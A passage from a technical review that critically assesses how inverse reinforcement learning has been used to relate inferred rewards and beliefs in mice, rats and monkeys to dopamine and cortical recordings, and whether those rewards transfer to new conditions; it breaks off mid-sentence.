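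Dopamine dipped and then peaked at nearly every change of syllable. The peaks were almost as large as those seen when hungry mice ate a piece of chocolate (2.12 compared with 2.36 in standardised units), although the chocolate figure comes from only ten responses. A classifier could not identify the current syllable from the peaks, and their size was unrelated to the mouse's position or to the previous syllable.

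After a large dopamine peak during one instance of a behavioural syllable, the mouse used that syllable more over the next several minutes. Its sequence of syllables also became harder to predict for the next several seconds. Within a session, mice tended to use a syllable more if it came with more dopamine on average. These relationships were modest. In held-out sessions, syllable use predicted from earlier dopamine had a correlation of 0.20 with actual use, compared with 0.04 when the researchers shifted the dopamine trace in time.

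### Stimulating dopamine during one syllable

To test whether dopamine caused these changes, Markowitz and colleagues used light to activate dopamine fibres as a mouse began a chosen syllable. They did this for 75 per cent of the detected instances, using quarter-second pulses that produced about as much dopamine as a natural peak. They targeted six syllables in each mouse, one after another. Twenty mice had light-sensitive dopamine neurons and twelve control mice did not.

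Stimulation made the mice use the target syllable more, and they continued to do so the next day without stimulation. Other syllables did not become more common. The pulses did not change how the mice moved at that moment, so they were not simply triggering the movement. In a further experiment, stimulating the mice only during the fastest instances of a syllable made later instances faster, and stimulating them only during the slowest made later instances slower.

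The effect varied widely between mice. Only nine of the twenty increased their use of the targets by more than any control mouse did. Mice whose natural dopamine peaks were more strongly related to later syllable use also tended to learn more from stimulation (r = 0.51).

In another experiment, described in the Allen Institute's *New study sheds light on how the brain learns to seek reward* (2023), Jonathan Tang, Rui Costa and colleagues also stimulated dopamine neurons when freely moving mice performed a target action. At first the mice performed the target action more often, along with similar actions and those they had made in the few seconds before stimulation. They then gradually narrowed in on the target. IRL applied early in that process would probably assign reward to several actions, although only one triggered the stimulation.

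Both experiments are good evidence that dopamine can reinforce spontaneous actions, but they do not show that mice compare the values of syllables. An animal that learns its policy directly could also use dopamine to strengthen whatever it has just done.

### A learning model with dopamine as its reward

Markowitz and colleagues then asked whether natural dopamine could account for the order in which mice used their syllables. They built a reinforcement learning model in which the state s was the current syllable, the action a was the next syllable, and the reward d was the size of the dopamine peak. After each transition, the model updated the value of the action by

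Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ d + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The researchers trained the model on the ten most common syllables and compared its final table of action values with the mice's actual transition frequencies. The two tables were more similar than they were when the researchers shuffled the dopamine in time. The similarity was greatest in a version where a large peak also made the next few choices more random.

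The comparison with shuffled dopamine is essential because the model learned from the mice's own transitions. Suppose every transition brings a dopamine peak of 1, α is 0.1, γ is zero and all values start at zero. A transition made 5 times ends with a value of 0.41, and one made 20 times ends with 0.88. The values would therefore correlate with transition frequency even though dopamine never varied. Shuffling leaves the transitions unchanged, so the improvement over the shuffled data is evidence that dopamine is informative. Markowitz and colleagues also report similar results from a version in which the model chose its own syllables.

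This result prompted the idea that if using dopamine as the reward produces the observed behavioural transitions, IRL might recover dopamine from those transitions. But many other rewards produce the same transitions, so IRL could recover any of them.

### Five reward maps

Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL, their switching model, to 159 of these sequences, using nine syllables. They chose five modes because prediction on held-out data levelled off at five. Two modes strongly rewarded entering a pause and discouraged leaving it. These became more common as sessions went on, which fits the tendency of mice to settle down in a new place.

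Each mode has a reward map with one number for each transition from one syllable to the next. The correlations between the five maps and mean dopamine were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Even the highest accounts for only 23 per cent of the variation between transitions, and the lowest for almost none.

Ke and colleagues do not compare these figures with a null model, correct for testing five modes or report results for individual mice. Nine syllables give 72 transitions from one syllable to a different one. If the 72 values were independent, chance would produce a correlation stronger than 0.23, positive or negative, about 5 per cent of the time. Three of the five maps pass that threshold. Correcting for five tests raises the threshold to about 0.30, and two maps still pass.

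However, the 72 values are probably far from independent. Markowitz and colleagues found that the dopamine peak during a syllable was unrelated to the syllable before it. If the dopamine map assigns each transition the peak during the syllable the mouse enters, all eight transitions into "rear" should have roughly the same dopamine value. The map would then contain about nine distinct values, and chance correlations would be much larger. For example, if half the variation in inferred reward were between destination syllables, the threshold would be about 0.47 for one test and 0.56 for five. Only one map would pass the lower threshold, and none would pass the higher one. A suitable null model would shuffle the dopamine values among the nine syllables and recalculate the correlation each time.

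A correlation in pooled data could come mainly from a few mice, so results for individual mice matter too. Markowitz and colleagues found that dopamine influenced some mice much more strongly than others. If dopamine shapes the inferred rewards, the two should match most closely in the mice it influences most.

### Would counting transitions do as well?

The most serious problem is that these rewards may only restate how often mice made each transition. Choosing an action in this model means choosing the next syllable, so the policy is a table of transition probabilities, as Ke and colleagues point out. The log-policy reward therefore fits perfectly within each mode.

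The logarithms of the transition frequencies probably correlate somewhat with the dopamine map, because mice use a syllable more if it comes with more dopamine, and transitions into a frequently used syllable are common. This correlation would reflect a real relationship between dopamine and behaviour, but Markowitz and colleagues had already found that relationship without inferring a reward. Neither IRL study reports the correlation, although the recordings are public and the calculation is easy.

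In one check, Ke and colleagues obtained very similar results with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.7, which is consistent with this explanation. A reward ten syllables ahead counts for 60 per cent of its full size at 0.95 but only 3 per cent at 0.7. If the rewards described goals that mice planned towards, one might expect this change to matter. The log-policy reward, by contrast, fits equally well with any discount factor.

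Other rewards fit the same transitions, and they can have very different correlations with dopamine. With the temperature at 1, each of them is the log-policy reward plus a shaping term, which leaves the value of every syllable free. Suppose mean dopamine depends only on the syllable s′ that the mouse enters, and call it D(s′). Giving each syllable s a value of −cD(s), for any number c, produces the reward

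r(s,s′) = log π(s′|s) − cD(s) + γcD(s′)

When γ is 0.95, the correlation between this reward and dopamine approaches about 0.7 as c becomes large and positive, and about −0.7 as c becomes large and negative. Changing c can produce any correlation between these limits without changing the predicted behaviour. All five reported correlations fall within this range.

Ke and colleagues did not use dopamine to choose among these rewards, so the match is not a result of selecting for it. But the rewards all have the same likelihood, so the choice depends on where the search starts and how it proceeds. Repeating the fit from different starting points would show how much this affects the correlations.

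Markowitz and colleagues also found that mice briefly chose less predictable sequences of behaviour after large dopamine peaks. SWIRL uses a fixed temperature, so it represents more random choices as weaker preferences. A mode with weak preferences might therefore be a period of high dopamine in which the mouse's goals are unchanged.

To show that IRL adds something, researchers would need to find that its rewards match dopamine better than log transition frequencies do. They should calculate both from the same sequences and modes, and test them on dopamine from mice left out of the fit. They should also account for running speed, because dopamine in this region was negatively correlated with it over periods shorter than ten seconds, and syllables such as pausing and walking differ in speed.

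### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Dopamine varies considerably between instances of the same transition, but ordinary IRL assigns each transition a single reward. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat the reward as random and infer a distribution for each transition. They applied the method to 159 sequences from the same recordings, this time with ten syllables. Two of them had also worked on SWIRL, so this is not an independent replication.

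Most IRL methods look for a reward under which the animal does at least as well on average as the model's policy. Wu and colleagues use a stricter comparison called first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, its outcomes are no more likely to fall below that threshold. Suppose option A gives one or three drops of juice with equal probability, and option B gives none or two. A dominates B. Option C, which gives none or five, has a higher average than A but does not dominate it, because C sometimes gives nothing while A always gives at least one drop.

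The method applies this comparison to returns, which are the discounted sums of the rewards along a sequence. If F(z) is the probability that a return is no greater than z, the penalty for violating dominance is

∫ max( 0, F_mouse(z) − F_model(z) ) dz

The penalty is 0 if the mouse gets the returns of option A and the model gets those of option B, and 1 if the options are reversed. The algorithm adjusts the reward distributions to reduce the penalty while keeping them close to a prior distribution. It alternates this step with adjusting the policy to get better returns.

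The policy also has to specify how the simulated agent handles risk. In the paper's main experiments, unless stated otherwise, the agent evaluates each action by the average of the worst 5 per cent of its possible returns. This lets the spread of a reward affect behaviour, because a risk-averse agent avoids options that sometimes turn out badly.

Wu and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.3 between mean inferred reward and mean dopamine. Their best version used a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can have a longer tail on one side, and had a higher correlation than versions with a symmetric distribution or a single fixed reward. This suggests a modest benefit from the richer model, but the transition-frequency objection also applies here, because each action is the choice of the next syllable and the researchers do not compare their rewards with transition counts. On these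 recordings, they judge the versions by how closely they match dopamine, not by how well they predict held-out syllables, so picking the best version could somewhat overstate the match.

They also compared the shapes of the distributions with those from Bayesian IRL, using the Wasserstein-1 distance. This distance is how far, on average, one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. If two distributions have the same shape but one is shifted by 0.5, the distance is 0.5. The skewed version of the new method was closer to dopamine than Bayesian IRL was.

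Bayesian IRL is a weak competitor in this test. It normally assumes that each transition has one fixed reward, and its distribution represents the researcher's uncertainty about that reward. More data should reduce this uncertainty, if the data can identify the reward, but dopamine would remain just as variable. Wu and colleagues note that Bayesian IRL matches only average returns, which contain no direct information about the shape of the reward distribution. Beating it therefore does not show that behaviour reveals that shape.

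### Can syllables reveal the shape of dopamine?

Wu and colleagues suggest that detailed features of dopamine, such as its variability, can be decoded "from behavior alone". The syllable sequences contain too little information to support this without strong assumptions. A skew-normal reward for each of 100 state–action pairs has 300 parameters (a centre, spread and skew for each pair), but a table of transitions between ten syllables has at most 90 independent probabilities.

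The dominance penalty cannot identify the rewards, because once the model makes the same transitions as the mouse, both have the same distribution of returns whatever the rewards are, and the penalty is zero. Requiring the policy to be a good response to the reward rules out some possibilities but can still leave more than one. Suppose a risk-averse agent makes a single choice and judges each option by its worst 5 per cent of outcomes. It would value a guaranteed reward of 1 about the same as a normally distributed reward with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.49, or one with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.97, so its choices could not show which of the three it was getting.

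The inferred shape therefore depends heavily on the prior, the assumed attitude to risk and the family of distributions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their method does not recover a unique reward. They chose the skew-normal family for the mice because of what they already knew about dopamine, so their result did not come from behaviour alone.

Their description of dopamine is also inconsistent. They justify the skew-normal family by saying that dopamine signals in rodents are known to be left-skewed, with the longer tail towards low values. Yet in their discussion of the results, they describe the recorded dopamine as often right-skewed and as having several peaks. A skew-normal distribution can skew in either direction, so the contradiction does not invalidate the fit, but it weakens the reason for choosing that family. The distribution also has only one peak, so it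 cannot reproduce the multiple peaks they describe.

The agreement in scale needs checking as well. Behaviour alone doesn't determine the zero point or size of a reward, but shifting or stretching either distribution changes the Wasserstein-1 distance. Markowitz and colleagues had standardised their dopamine traces. Wu and colleagues recommend a standard normal prior when the true distribution is unknown, which would put the inferred rewards on a similar scale and could account for some of the closeness. A simple control would keep the same prior and distribution family but shuffle the inferred distributions among transitions. If the distance hardly changed, the method would have learned little about individual transitions.

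### What should dopamine match?

Both IRL studies compare dopamine with the inferred reward, but dopamine may signal something else, such as a reward prediction error. Markowitz and colleagues treated dopamine as a reward in their model because this fitted better than one version that treated it as a prediction error. They caution that other prediction-error versions are also consistent with their data, and that mice responded to stimulation too quickly for them to distinguish the two possibilities.

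The choice matters because the two quantities can differ greatly for the same transition. For example, a mouse might walk after 80 per cent of rears and groom after the other 20 per cent.

| What dopamine carries | Walking | Grooming |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Could be higher or lower than for grooming | Could be higher or lower than for walking |
| Reward prediction error, with soft values | −0.22 | −1.61 |
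| Surprise at the action | 0.22 | 1.61 |

The transitions do not determine which reward is larger, because shaping can change the difference between the rewards without changing the transitions. Shaping does not change the prediction error, which with soft values is the log of the transition probability, as in the toy maze. Researchers who think that dopamine carries this kind of error should therefore compare dopamine directly with log transition frequencies.

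If dopamine instead signals that an action was unexpected, that correlation should be negative. Markowitz and colleagues say their results are consistent with this possibility, because dopamine was related to the probability of the next syllable but not to its identity. Other findings in the study are harder to reconcile with it. A groom should be more surprising after a syllable that rarely leads to grooming, yet the size of the dopamine peak was unrelated to the preceding syllable. Mice also used syllables more when those syllables came with more dopamine, the opposite of what would be expected if dopamine mainly marked rare actions.

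Markowitz and colleagues suggest several other explanations. Dopamine might be an output of the motor system that affects later movements, or it might reflect the difference between what the mouse expected to sense and what it sensed. The brain might also treat random fluctuations in dopamine as if they were rewards, although the researchers think this is unlikely because behaviour changed in a characteristic way over each session. Dopamine could also set the rate of learning, as Coddington and colleagues propose for a different part of the striatum. In that case it need not match reward, prediction error or action probability.

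The stimulation experiment could help separate reward from transition frequency. Suppose stimulation raises a syllable's share of choices from 10 to 20 per cent, and the share stays there the next day without stimulation. A log-policy reward fitted to the second day would still be 0.81 higher, relative to the alternatives, than before training. If dopamine during that syllable had already returned to its original level, the inferred reward would reflect the mouse's habit rather than its current dopamine. Researchers could look for this difference in the eight mice in Markowitz and colleagues' study that had both stimulation and a dopamine sensor.

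## Inferred rewards and beliefs compared with recordings from the cortex

The dopamine studies inferred a reward from behaviour and then checked how well it matched a brain signal. NeuRL, a method from the University of Freiburg, instead estimates the inferred reward from recorded neurons and uses the estimate to predict what the animal will do. Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues introduced the method in a 2021 workshop paper, *NeuRL*, and extended it in a longer 2022 paper with the same title.

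### From spikes to a reward to an action

Rats had to hold a lever for 1.6 seconds until it vibrated, then release it within 0.6 seconds to get sugar water. The recordings covered 30 neurons over 104 trials in one rat and 33 neurons over 184 trials in the other. All the neurons were in the rostral forelimb area, which corresponds to premotor cortex and helps plan forelimb movements.

NeuRL first infers rewards from behaviour alone, using how often the rats released the lever at each time step. The state is the time since the rat pressed the lever, in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the two actions are to hold and to release. NeuRL uses the solver from HIQL, the switching model for mice in the labyrinth, so each action at each time step gets its own reward. As in the labyrinth, these rewards are flexible enough to reproduce the behaviour, and the resulting policy exactly matches the real distribution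 of release times.

Kalweit and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict these rewards from the spikes in each time step. For a new trial, they used the network to convert the spikes into rewards, then calculated action values and a soft-optimal policy from those rewards. They counted a release as predicted at a time step if its probability at that step exceeded 0.6.

NeuRL was compared with a random controller and with two decoders that predict actions directly from spikes, a logistic regression and a neural-network classifier. Each decoder was tested on a tenth of the trials at a time, after being trained on the rest.

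| Decoder | Rat 1, exact time step | Rat 1, within two steps | Rat 2, exact time step | Rat 2, within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRL | 36% | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Neural-network classifier | 21% | 37% | 34% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 15% | 29% | 33% | 47% |
| Random | 4% | 29% | 12% | 46% |

NeuRL clearly did best, but how much of its accuracy came from the neurons is uncertain. The reward it learned to predict is the same on every trial for a given time step and action. Single trials contain few spikes, so the researchers also gave all the trained decoders the time since the trial began. NeuRL's network could therefore learn the reward perfectly from elapsed time alone, and it would then predict the same release time on every trial.

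A clock of this kind might do very well. In *Mechanisms of Premotor-Motor Cortex Interactions during Goal Directed Behavior*, Alyahyay, Kalweit and colleagues (2023) trained 11 rats on a similar task. With a 1.6-second hold, the rats responded correctly on 88 per cent of trials. The response window covers three time steps. If the two rats in the NeuRL study were as accurate, always guessing the middle step would be right to within one step on 88 per cent of trials, compared with 49 and 62 per cent for NeuRL. Neither NeuRL paper includes a clock among its baselines. Shuffling the spikes between trials while keeping the elapsed time unchanged would also show how much the neurons contribute.

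The baselines had another disadvantage because they classified each time step using only the activity in that step. In NeuRL's formula, the value of holding includes rewards predicted from spikes later in the same trial, and those spikes may reflect the release itself. NeuRL's lead could therefore come from using more of the recording, so it is weak evidence that reward is a useful link between neurons and actions.

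### Silencing premotor neurons

A model that links neurons to actions can also predict the effect of silencing some of those neurons. Kalweit and colleagues identified ten neurons that project from the rostral forelimb area to the caudal forelimb area, which corresponds to primary motor cortex and controls the movement itself. In the model, they set the activity of 60 per cent of these neurons to zero, the share they expected to silence in real rats. They then used light to inhibit the same pathway in four other rats.

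Silencing the pathway after the cue slowed reactions in both the model and the rats, and silencing it during the hold had no significant effect in either. Logistic regression and the neural-network classifier did not reproduce this pattern, but these two models again received the elapsed time, which would let them predict releases without relying much on the silenced neurons. For this test, NeuRL used a linear combination of each neuron's average activity over all trials, so the models differed in their inputs as well as in whether they used a reward.

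The linear fit also has an identifiability problem. The task has 13 time steps, so each action has 13 rewards to explain. If the fit included all 30 or 33 recorded neurons, many sets of weights would explain these rewards perfectly but could imply different effects when a particular neuron stops firing.

Alyahyay and colleagues recorded 46 neurons in the rostral forelimb area of three rats and found that 21 projected to the caudal forelimb area. Eleven of these were more active while the rat held the lever, and ten were more active after the cue. Light could not silence one group without the other, so the researchers used NeuRL to simulate silencing one group alone. They then tested, in four rats, the prediction for silencing the whole pathway.

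| Neurons silenced | NeuRL's prediction | Result in rats |
|---|---|---|
| All, before the cue | 16.6% fewer early releases, reactions 15 ms faster | Conflicting reports on early releases, no significant change in reaction time |
| All, after the cue | 9.3% more late releases, reactions 70 ms slower | No change in errors, reactions about 20 ms slower |
| Preparation neurons, before the cue | 60% more early releases, reactions 55 ms faster | Not tested |
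| Movement neurons, after the cue | 92% more late releases, reactions 336 ms slower | Not tested |

The preprint is inconsistent about the early releases. According to the main text, inhibition before the cue increased them by 8.2 per cent, but a figure caption describes a significant decrease. If the main text is right, NeuRL predicted the wrong direction, although the researchers say the result matches the prediction. The slower reactions after the cue support the model, but the evidence is modest (p = 0.044), and one would expect silencing a pathway to motor cortex to slow movement.

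The simulations produced far smaller p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰. Those values depend on how many trials the researchers chose to simulate, so they provide little evidence about whether the prediction would hold in another rat.

NeuRL predicts that the preparation neurons hold back movement while the movement neurons promote it. Other results in the same study, which do not depend on an inferred reward, make it plausible that the preparation neurons inhibit movement. When the researchers silenced the pathway during the hold, 10 of the 16 affected neurons in the deep layers of the caudal forelimb area became more active, which suggests that the pathway normally suppresses them. Electron microscopy showed that 38 of 120 labelled connections were onto a type of inhibitory cell.

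The study later appeared in *Cell Reports*. The University of Freiburg's *From Planning to Action* describes the study's central proposal, that a movement can begin only once premotor activity has shifted to neurons that mainly contact excitatory cells in motor cortex. This hypothesis about how the brain times a movement does not require any of these neurons to represent a reward.

### Reward or movement?

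The inferred reward depends only on the state and the action, which in the lever task are the elapsed time and whether the rat holds or releases the lever. Any neuron that ramps up during the wait, or fires as the paw moves, will help to predict the inferred reward. Such neurons are common in the recorded area, which prepares forelimb movements. Decoding the inferred reward from this area therefore cannot show that its neurons represent how good an action is.

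Kalweit and colleagues say their method infers a subject's "true underlying immediate scalar reward function". Alyahyay and colleagues more cautiously say they estimate long-term reward "without assuming a similar mechanism in the rodent's brain". On the more cautious reading, NeuRL is a tool for predicting which neurons affect behaviour. The silencing experiments test those predictions but, like the deletion of sensory neurons in worms, do not show that the neurons encode the inferred value.

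To separate reward from movement, an experimenter has to vary the reward while keeping the action the same. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes a second before a fast release and 10 before a slow one, regardless of reward. A rat releases quickly on 80 per cent of trials when thirsty and on 40 per cent after drinking. The neuron's average rate therefore falls from 18 to 14, and it seems to track the value of water. But its rate before fast releases is 20 in both conditions, so the fall comes from the change in movement. A neuron that represented the value of water should fire differently in the two conditions even when the movements match.

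The experimenter could vary the size of the sugar-water reward in the same way, announcing it with a sound at the start of each trial. They would fit a reward function to each condition and compare neural activity on trials with the same release time and lever movement. They could also keep the reward the same and change the action, for instance by having the rat use its other paw. If the activity reflects reward rather than a command to one paw, it should persist when the rat switches paws. Neither NeuRL study used these controls, and the per-trial predictions used only one reward function for each rat.

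Similar doubts arise when researchers infer an expectation instead of a reward. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025) reports signals throughout the mouse brain that reflect a "subjective prior", an expectation based on the animal's previous actions. The paper acknowledges that these signals might be motor preparation or attention, but argues that the label matters less than the signals' properties, such as predicting the mouse's choices. But a habit of preparing to repeat the last movement would also depend on previous actions and predict choices. The signals in early visual areas are harder to explain as motor preparation, though they could still reflect attention.

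### Inferring beliefs as well as rewards

Inverse rational control extends IRL to animals that cannot observe everything relevant to their choices. It infers both what the animal wants and what it believes about the world, assuming that the animal acts sensibly given its beliefs, which may be wrong. Its developers call such an animal rational but not optimal.

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The animal does not see the state s, such as whether a closed box contains food, but receives an observation o that depends on it. It combines its observations into a belief b(s), the probability it gives to each possible state. After action a and a new observation, the belief becomes

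b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum over the possible previous states s predicts the new state from the old belief. The factor in front then weights each state in that prediction by how likely the observation is in that state. The animal chooses actions by their values given its belief, so the belief has the same role here as position in the maze had for a mouse with full knowledge.

*Inverse Rational Control* uses a foraging task with two boxes as an example. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured light gives an unreliable clue to whether food is there. The agent can walk between the boxes, press a button to open one, or rest in the middle. Food gives a reward of 1, and resting gives 0.2 per step. Pressing the button subtracts 0.3, and walking from one box to the other subtracts 0.4.

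In box 1, food appears with probability 0.15 per time step when the box is empty and disappears with probability 0.05 when it is full. The simulated agent mistakenly believes that these probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. Just after emptying the box, it knows that no food is left. If we ignore the light, the probability it assigns to food being present rises to 20 per cent after one step and 34 per cent after two. The correct figures are 15 and 27 per cent.

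If the agent considered only the immediate payoff, it would press as soon as its belief exceeded 30 per cent, which happens after two steps. If it had the correct probabilities, it would wait for a third step. A researcher who assumed that it knew those probabilities would have to infer a cost of pressing below 0.27 to explain the early press, although the real cost is 0.30.

If the agent sees a colour of light that it thinks is twice as likely when food is present, its belief that there is food rises from 34 to 51 per cent, while the cost of pressing does not change. Comparing how long it waits after different colours therefore helps to separate beliefs from costs in a way that a single waiting time cannot. The fit uses expectation-maximisation, as the switching models do, with the belief as the hidden variable instead of the mode. It alternates between estimating the agent's beliefs from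 its observations and actions, and adjusting the assumed probabilities, rewards and costs to make the actions more likely. In the simulation, it recovered both the agent's mistaken model of the boxes and its reward function.

This reward function contains only a few positive and negative rewards, rather than a separate number for every state and action, so a log-policy reward could not simply replace it. The restriction depends on the assumption that the animal understands how the task works and is mistaken only about the numbers. If a monkey thought that pressing one box filled the other, that assumption would be false and the inferred preferences would probably be wrong.

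The two-box analysis also assumes that the experimenter knows what the agent observed. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) removed this assumption in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, because an animal's senses add noise that the experimenter cannot observe. They also allowed continuous movement, and tested their method on a simulated version of "catching fireflies", a navigation task. Monkeys performing this task use a joystick to steer through a virtual scene towards a target that appears only briefly, so they have to estimate their position from the visual motion around them.

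A monkey that thinks it is moving 25 per cent faster than it really is will stop after 3.2 metres when the target is 4 metres away, believing it has arrived. If ordinary IRL makes the wrong assumption about what the monkey knows, it might infer that the monkey likes stopping short. Kwon and colleagues trained neural networks to act well under a range of possible beliefs and rewards, then searched that range for the combination that made an agent's path most likely. Because the experimenter cannot see the agent's observations, the method averages over many sequences of observations that could have led to the path. In simulations, it recovered the true beliefs and rewards of agents that were rational in the sense the method assumes.

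### Looking for the beliefs in neural activity

An animal's beliefs can change while it stays still, which partly answers the objection that the neural signals reflect movement. An animal waiting at a box may become more confident that food has arrived, and a change of colour can shift that belief before the animal does anything. A neural signal that followed these changes would be hard to explain as a movement command, provided the experimenter also ruled out preparation for the next press.

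Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, combined inverse rational control with an analysis of neural activity, but both the behaviour and the neural data came from simulated agents. In a talk on this work, Xaq Pitkow describes training an artificial neural network on a version of the foraging task. The researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour, then examined the activity of its units for those beliefs, how they changed over time and how they led to actions.

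Testing how beliefs change is more demanding than correlating one inferred quantity with neural activity. If a pattern of activity represents a belief of 34 per cent, a colour that suggests food should move it to the pattern for 51 per cent, as the belief equation requires. A signal that only tracked elapsed time would not respond to the colour. The analysis succeeded in the artificial network, which shows that it can work when a system has learned to track hidden food, but not that an animal's brain does the same.

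*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen and a co-author, 2022) describes the first use of inverse rational control on experimental data. It interprets monkeys' steering in terms of where they thought they were, how uncertain they were and how they weighed rewards against the costs of acting. However, a fit to steering is evidence only about behaviour.

The closest test with real neurons is a foraging study by Shahidi, Franch and colleagues (2024), *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques*. The team included Pitkow and Paul Schrater, who had helped develop inverse rational control. They recorded 1,323 single neurons and small clusters in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys walked freely between two boxes, where food arrived at random times and stayed until they pressed a button. They could not see whether a box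 contained food. The researchers read the monkeys' beliefs from neural activity instead of inferring them by fitting an inverse model to behaviour, so the study tests inverse rational control only indirectly.

Shahidi and colleagues looked for patterns of neural activity related to two things a monkey could use to predict food: how long it had waited since its last press, and how much of its recent food had come from the current box. These patterns were better than the two measured quantities at predicting whether the monkey would switch boxes after a press, and as good as the activity of all the recorded neurons. The researchers take this as a sign that the patterns reflect what the monkey believed about the boxes, including its errors.

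Unlike the NeuRL studies, this one included controls for movement. The researchers removed the part of the neural activity related to walking. They also tracked one monkey's head, arm and eye movements, and found no significant difference between those before presses that led it to stay and those before presses that led it to switch. These controls make it less likely that visible movement explains the result, but the monkey may have already begun to plan its departure, which would also predict a switch.

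A further comparison could distinguish a monkey's belief about food from its sense of elapsed time. The average delay before food arrived ranged from 10 to 30 seconds across blocks of the experiment. After a 10-second wait, the chance that food is present is 63 per cent with the shortest average delay and 28 per cent with the longest. A monkey that has learned the current average delay should therefore hold different beliefs in different blocks after the same wait. Researchers could infer these beliefs from behaviour in some sessions, then use other sessions to test whether neural activity differs between blocks as predicted, even when the monkey has waited equally long and then makes the same choice.

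## Whether inferred rewards predict behaviour under new conditions

Besides comparing an inferred reward with neural data, researchers can test whether it transfers to new conditions. Such transfer is often why engineers infer a reward at all. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Stuart Russell's argument that a reward is easier to transfer than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while leaving the reward unchanged. This is a sensible principle for designing a robot that copies an expert, but it is a hypothesis when applied to a mouse, because the mouse may have only a policy.

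### Four tests of increasing difficulty

The easiest test is to predict held-out trials from the same animals, but a table of turn frequencies can also do this. A harder test is to fit the reward to nine mice, say, and predict the behaviour of a tenth. Success would show that the model had not merely captured the quirks of the nine, but if mice share turning habits, a policy averaged over the nine would also predict the tenth.

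A new starting point is usually a minor change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that transfer to new starting states is trivial to guarantee, because the best action at a node does not depend on where the run began. A copied policy also transfers, since it gives a turn probability for each node however the mouse got there. The exception is a start in a part of the maze that the mouse never visited during the fit. A copied policy has no turn probabilities for those nodes, but a reward combined with a floor plan still gives a prediction.

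The hardest test of an inferred reward is to change the environment or the animal's needs, for example by blocking a corridor, moving the water or letting the mouse drink its fill. Pursuing a reward and following a stored policy would lead to different choices at familiar junctions only after such a change. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, none of the standard models of behaviour can guarantee that an inferred reward gives the right policy once the transitions or the discount factor change.

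The remedy is to fit the reward in several environments, as Rolland and colleagues showed in theory. Because demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments. The method first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks whichever would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It needed significantly fewer demonstrations to learn a transferable reward. An experimenter could choose which corridors to block in the same way.

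### What the animal studies have tested

Most IRL studies of animals have reported scores only for the easiest test.

| Study | Animals | Hardest test with a reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Worms on a temperature gradient | Held-out movements |
| Hirakawa and colleagues | Shearwaters | Gaps in recorded tracks |
| Pinsler and colleagues | Homing pigeons | The next 30 seconds of the same flight |
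| Ashwood and colleagues | Mice in the labyrinth | Held-out runs |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mice in the labyrinth and at two spouts | Held-out runs and trials |
| Kalweit and colleagues | Rats holding a lever | Held-out trials |
| Jha and colleagues (2024) | Mice in the labyrinth | Held-out moves |
| Ke and colleagues | Mice in the labyrinth and an empty arena | Held-out sequences |
| Sheng and colleagues | Mice in the labyrinth | Held-out sequences |
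| Jha and colleagues (2026) | Mice hunting crickets and learning a cued maze | Held-out actions, plus generated behaviour |

A few studies came close to testing inferred rewards under new conditions. Yamaguchi and colleagues simulated worms starting at three temperatures, but had no real worms to compare them with at two of those temperatures. Pinsler and colleagues did not measure how well their inferred rewards transferred to a free flight. Kalweit and colleagues simulated neural silencing, which changes the brain but not the task or the rat's needs.

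Ashwood and colleagues fitted the thirsty and non-thirsty labyrinth mice separately and did not test whether the thirsty group's reward predicted the other group's behaviour. If that prediction had failed, thirst would not have been the only possible cause, because the groups contained different animals and only the thirsty group had a water port in the maze.

A limited search of preprints and the biomedical literature (three queries) found no study that inferred a reward from an animal's behaviour in one condition and then tested, without refitting it, how well it predicted behaviour in another. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) was the closest the search found. It trained a model on male silkmoths walking towards a virtual odour source, some with wind and visual cues and some without. The researchers then gave the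 model the label of the opposite condition and had it generate new paths. But the training data included both conditions, and the researchers assumed that the reward was reaching the source.

The moth model also seems to have predicted a change in the wrong direction. Real moths took longer paths without wind or visual cues, so restoring those cues should have shortened the model's paths. It lengthened them, although Fujii and colleagues describe the increase as expected.

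Economists have done better with people, using models that are mathematically close to IRL. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated Danish households' preferences about cars under very high taxes on new ones, then simulated their choices under lower taxes that Denmark had hardly tried. Such a forecast tests the model only when someone compares it with what people do. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin made this kind of comparison in 2006. They fitted a model of Mexican parents' schooling decisions using only data from before a new school subsidy began, and its predictions tracked the effects measured in a randomised trial.

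Todd and Wolpin had an advantage that IRL on animals usually lacks, because the subsidy was money and their model already included how families responded to money, such as the wages a child could earn by leaving school. A reward map of a maze has no common unit for working out how much a mouse would value a new port or a different drink.

### What a goal, a stored policy and a predictive map imply

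Psychologists have run transfer tests on rodents for about a century, without fitting any reward. Their results show how likely an inferred reward, held fixed, is to predict behaviour under new conditions, and which kind of change would be most informative. These experiments can reveal whether an animal plans towards a goal, has only a stored policy, or is somewhere in between.

Such an animal uses a successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993. It stores predictions of where it will go, separately from how good each place is. Let M(s,s′) be the number of future visits to state s′ that the animal expects when it starts in s and behaves as usual, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

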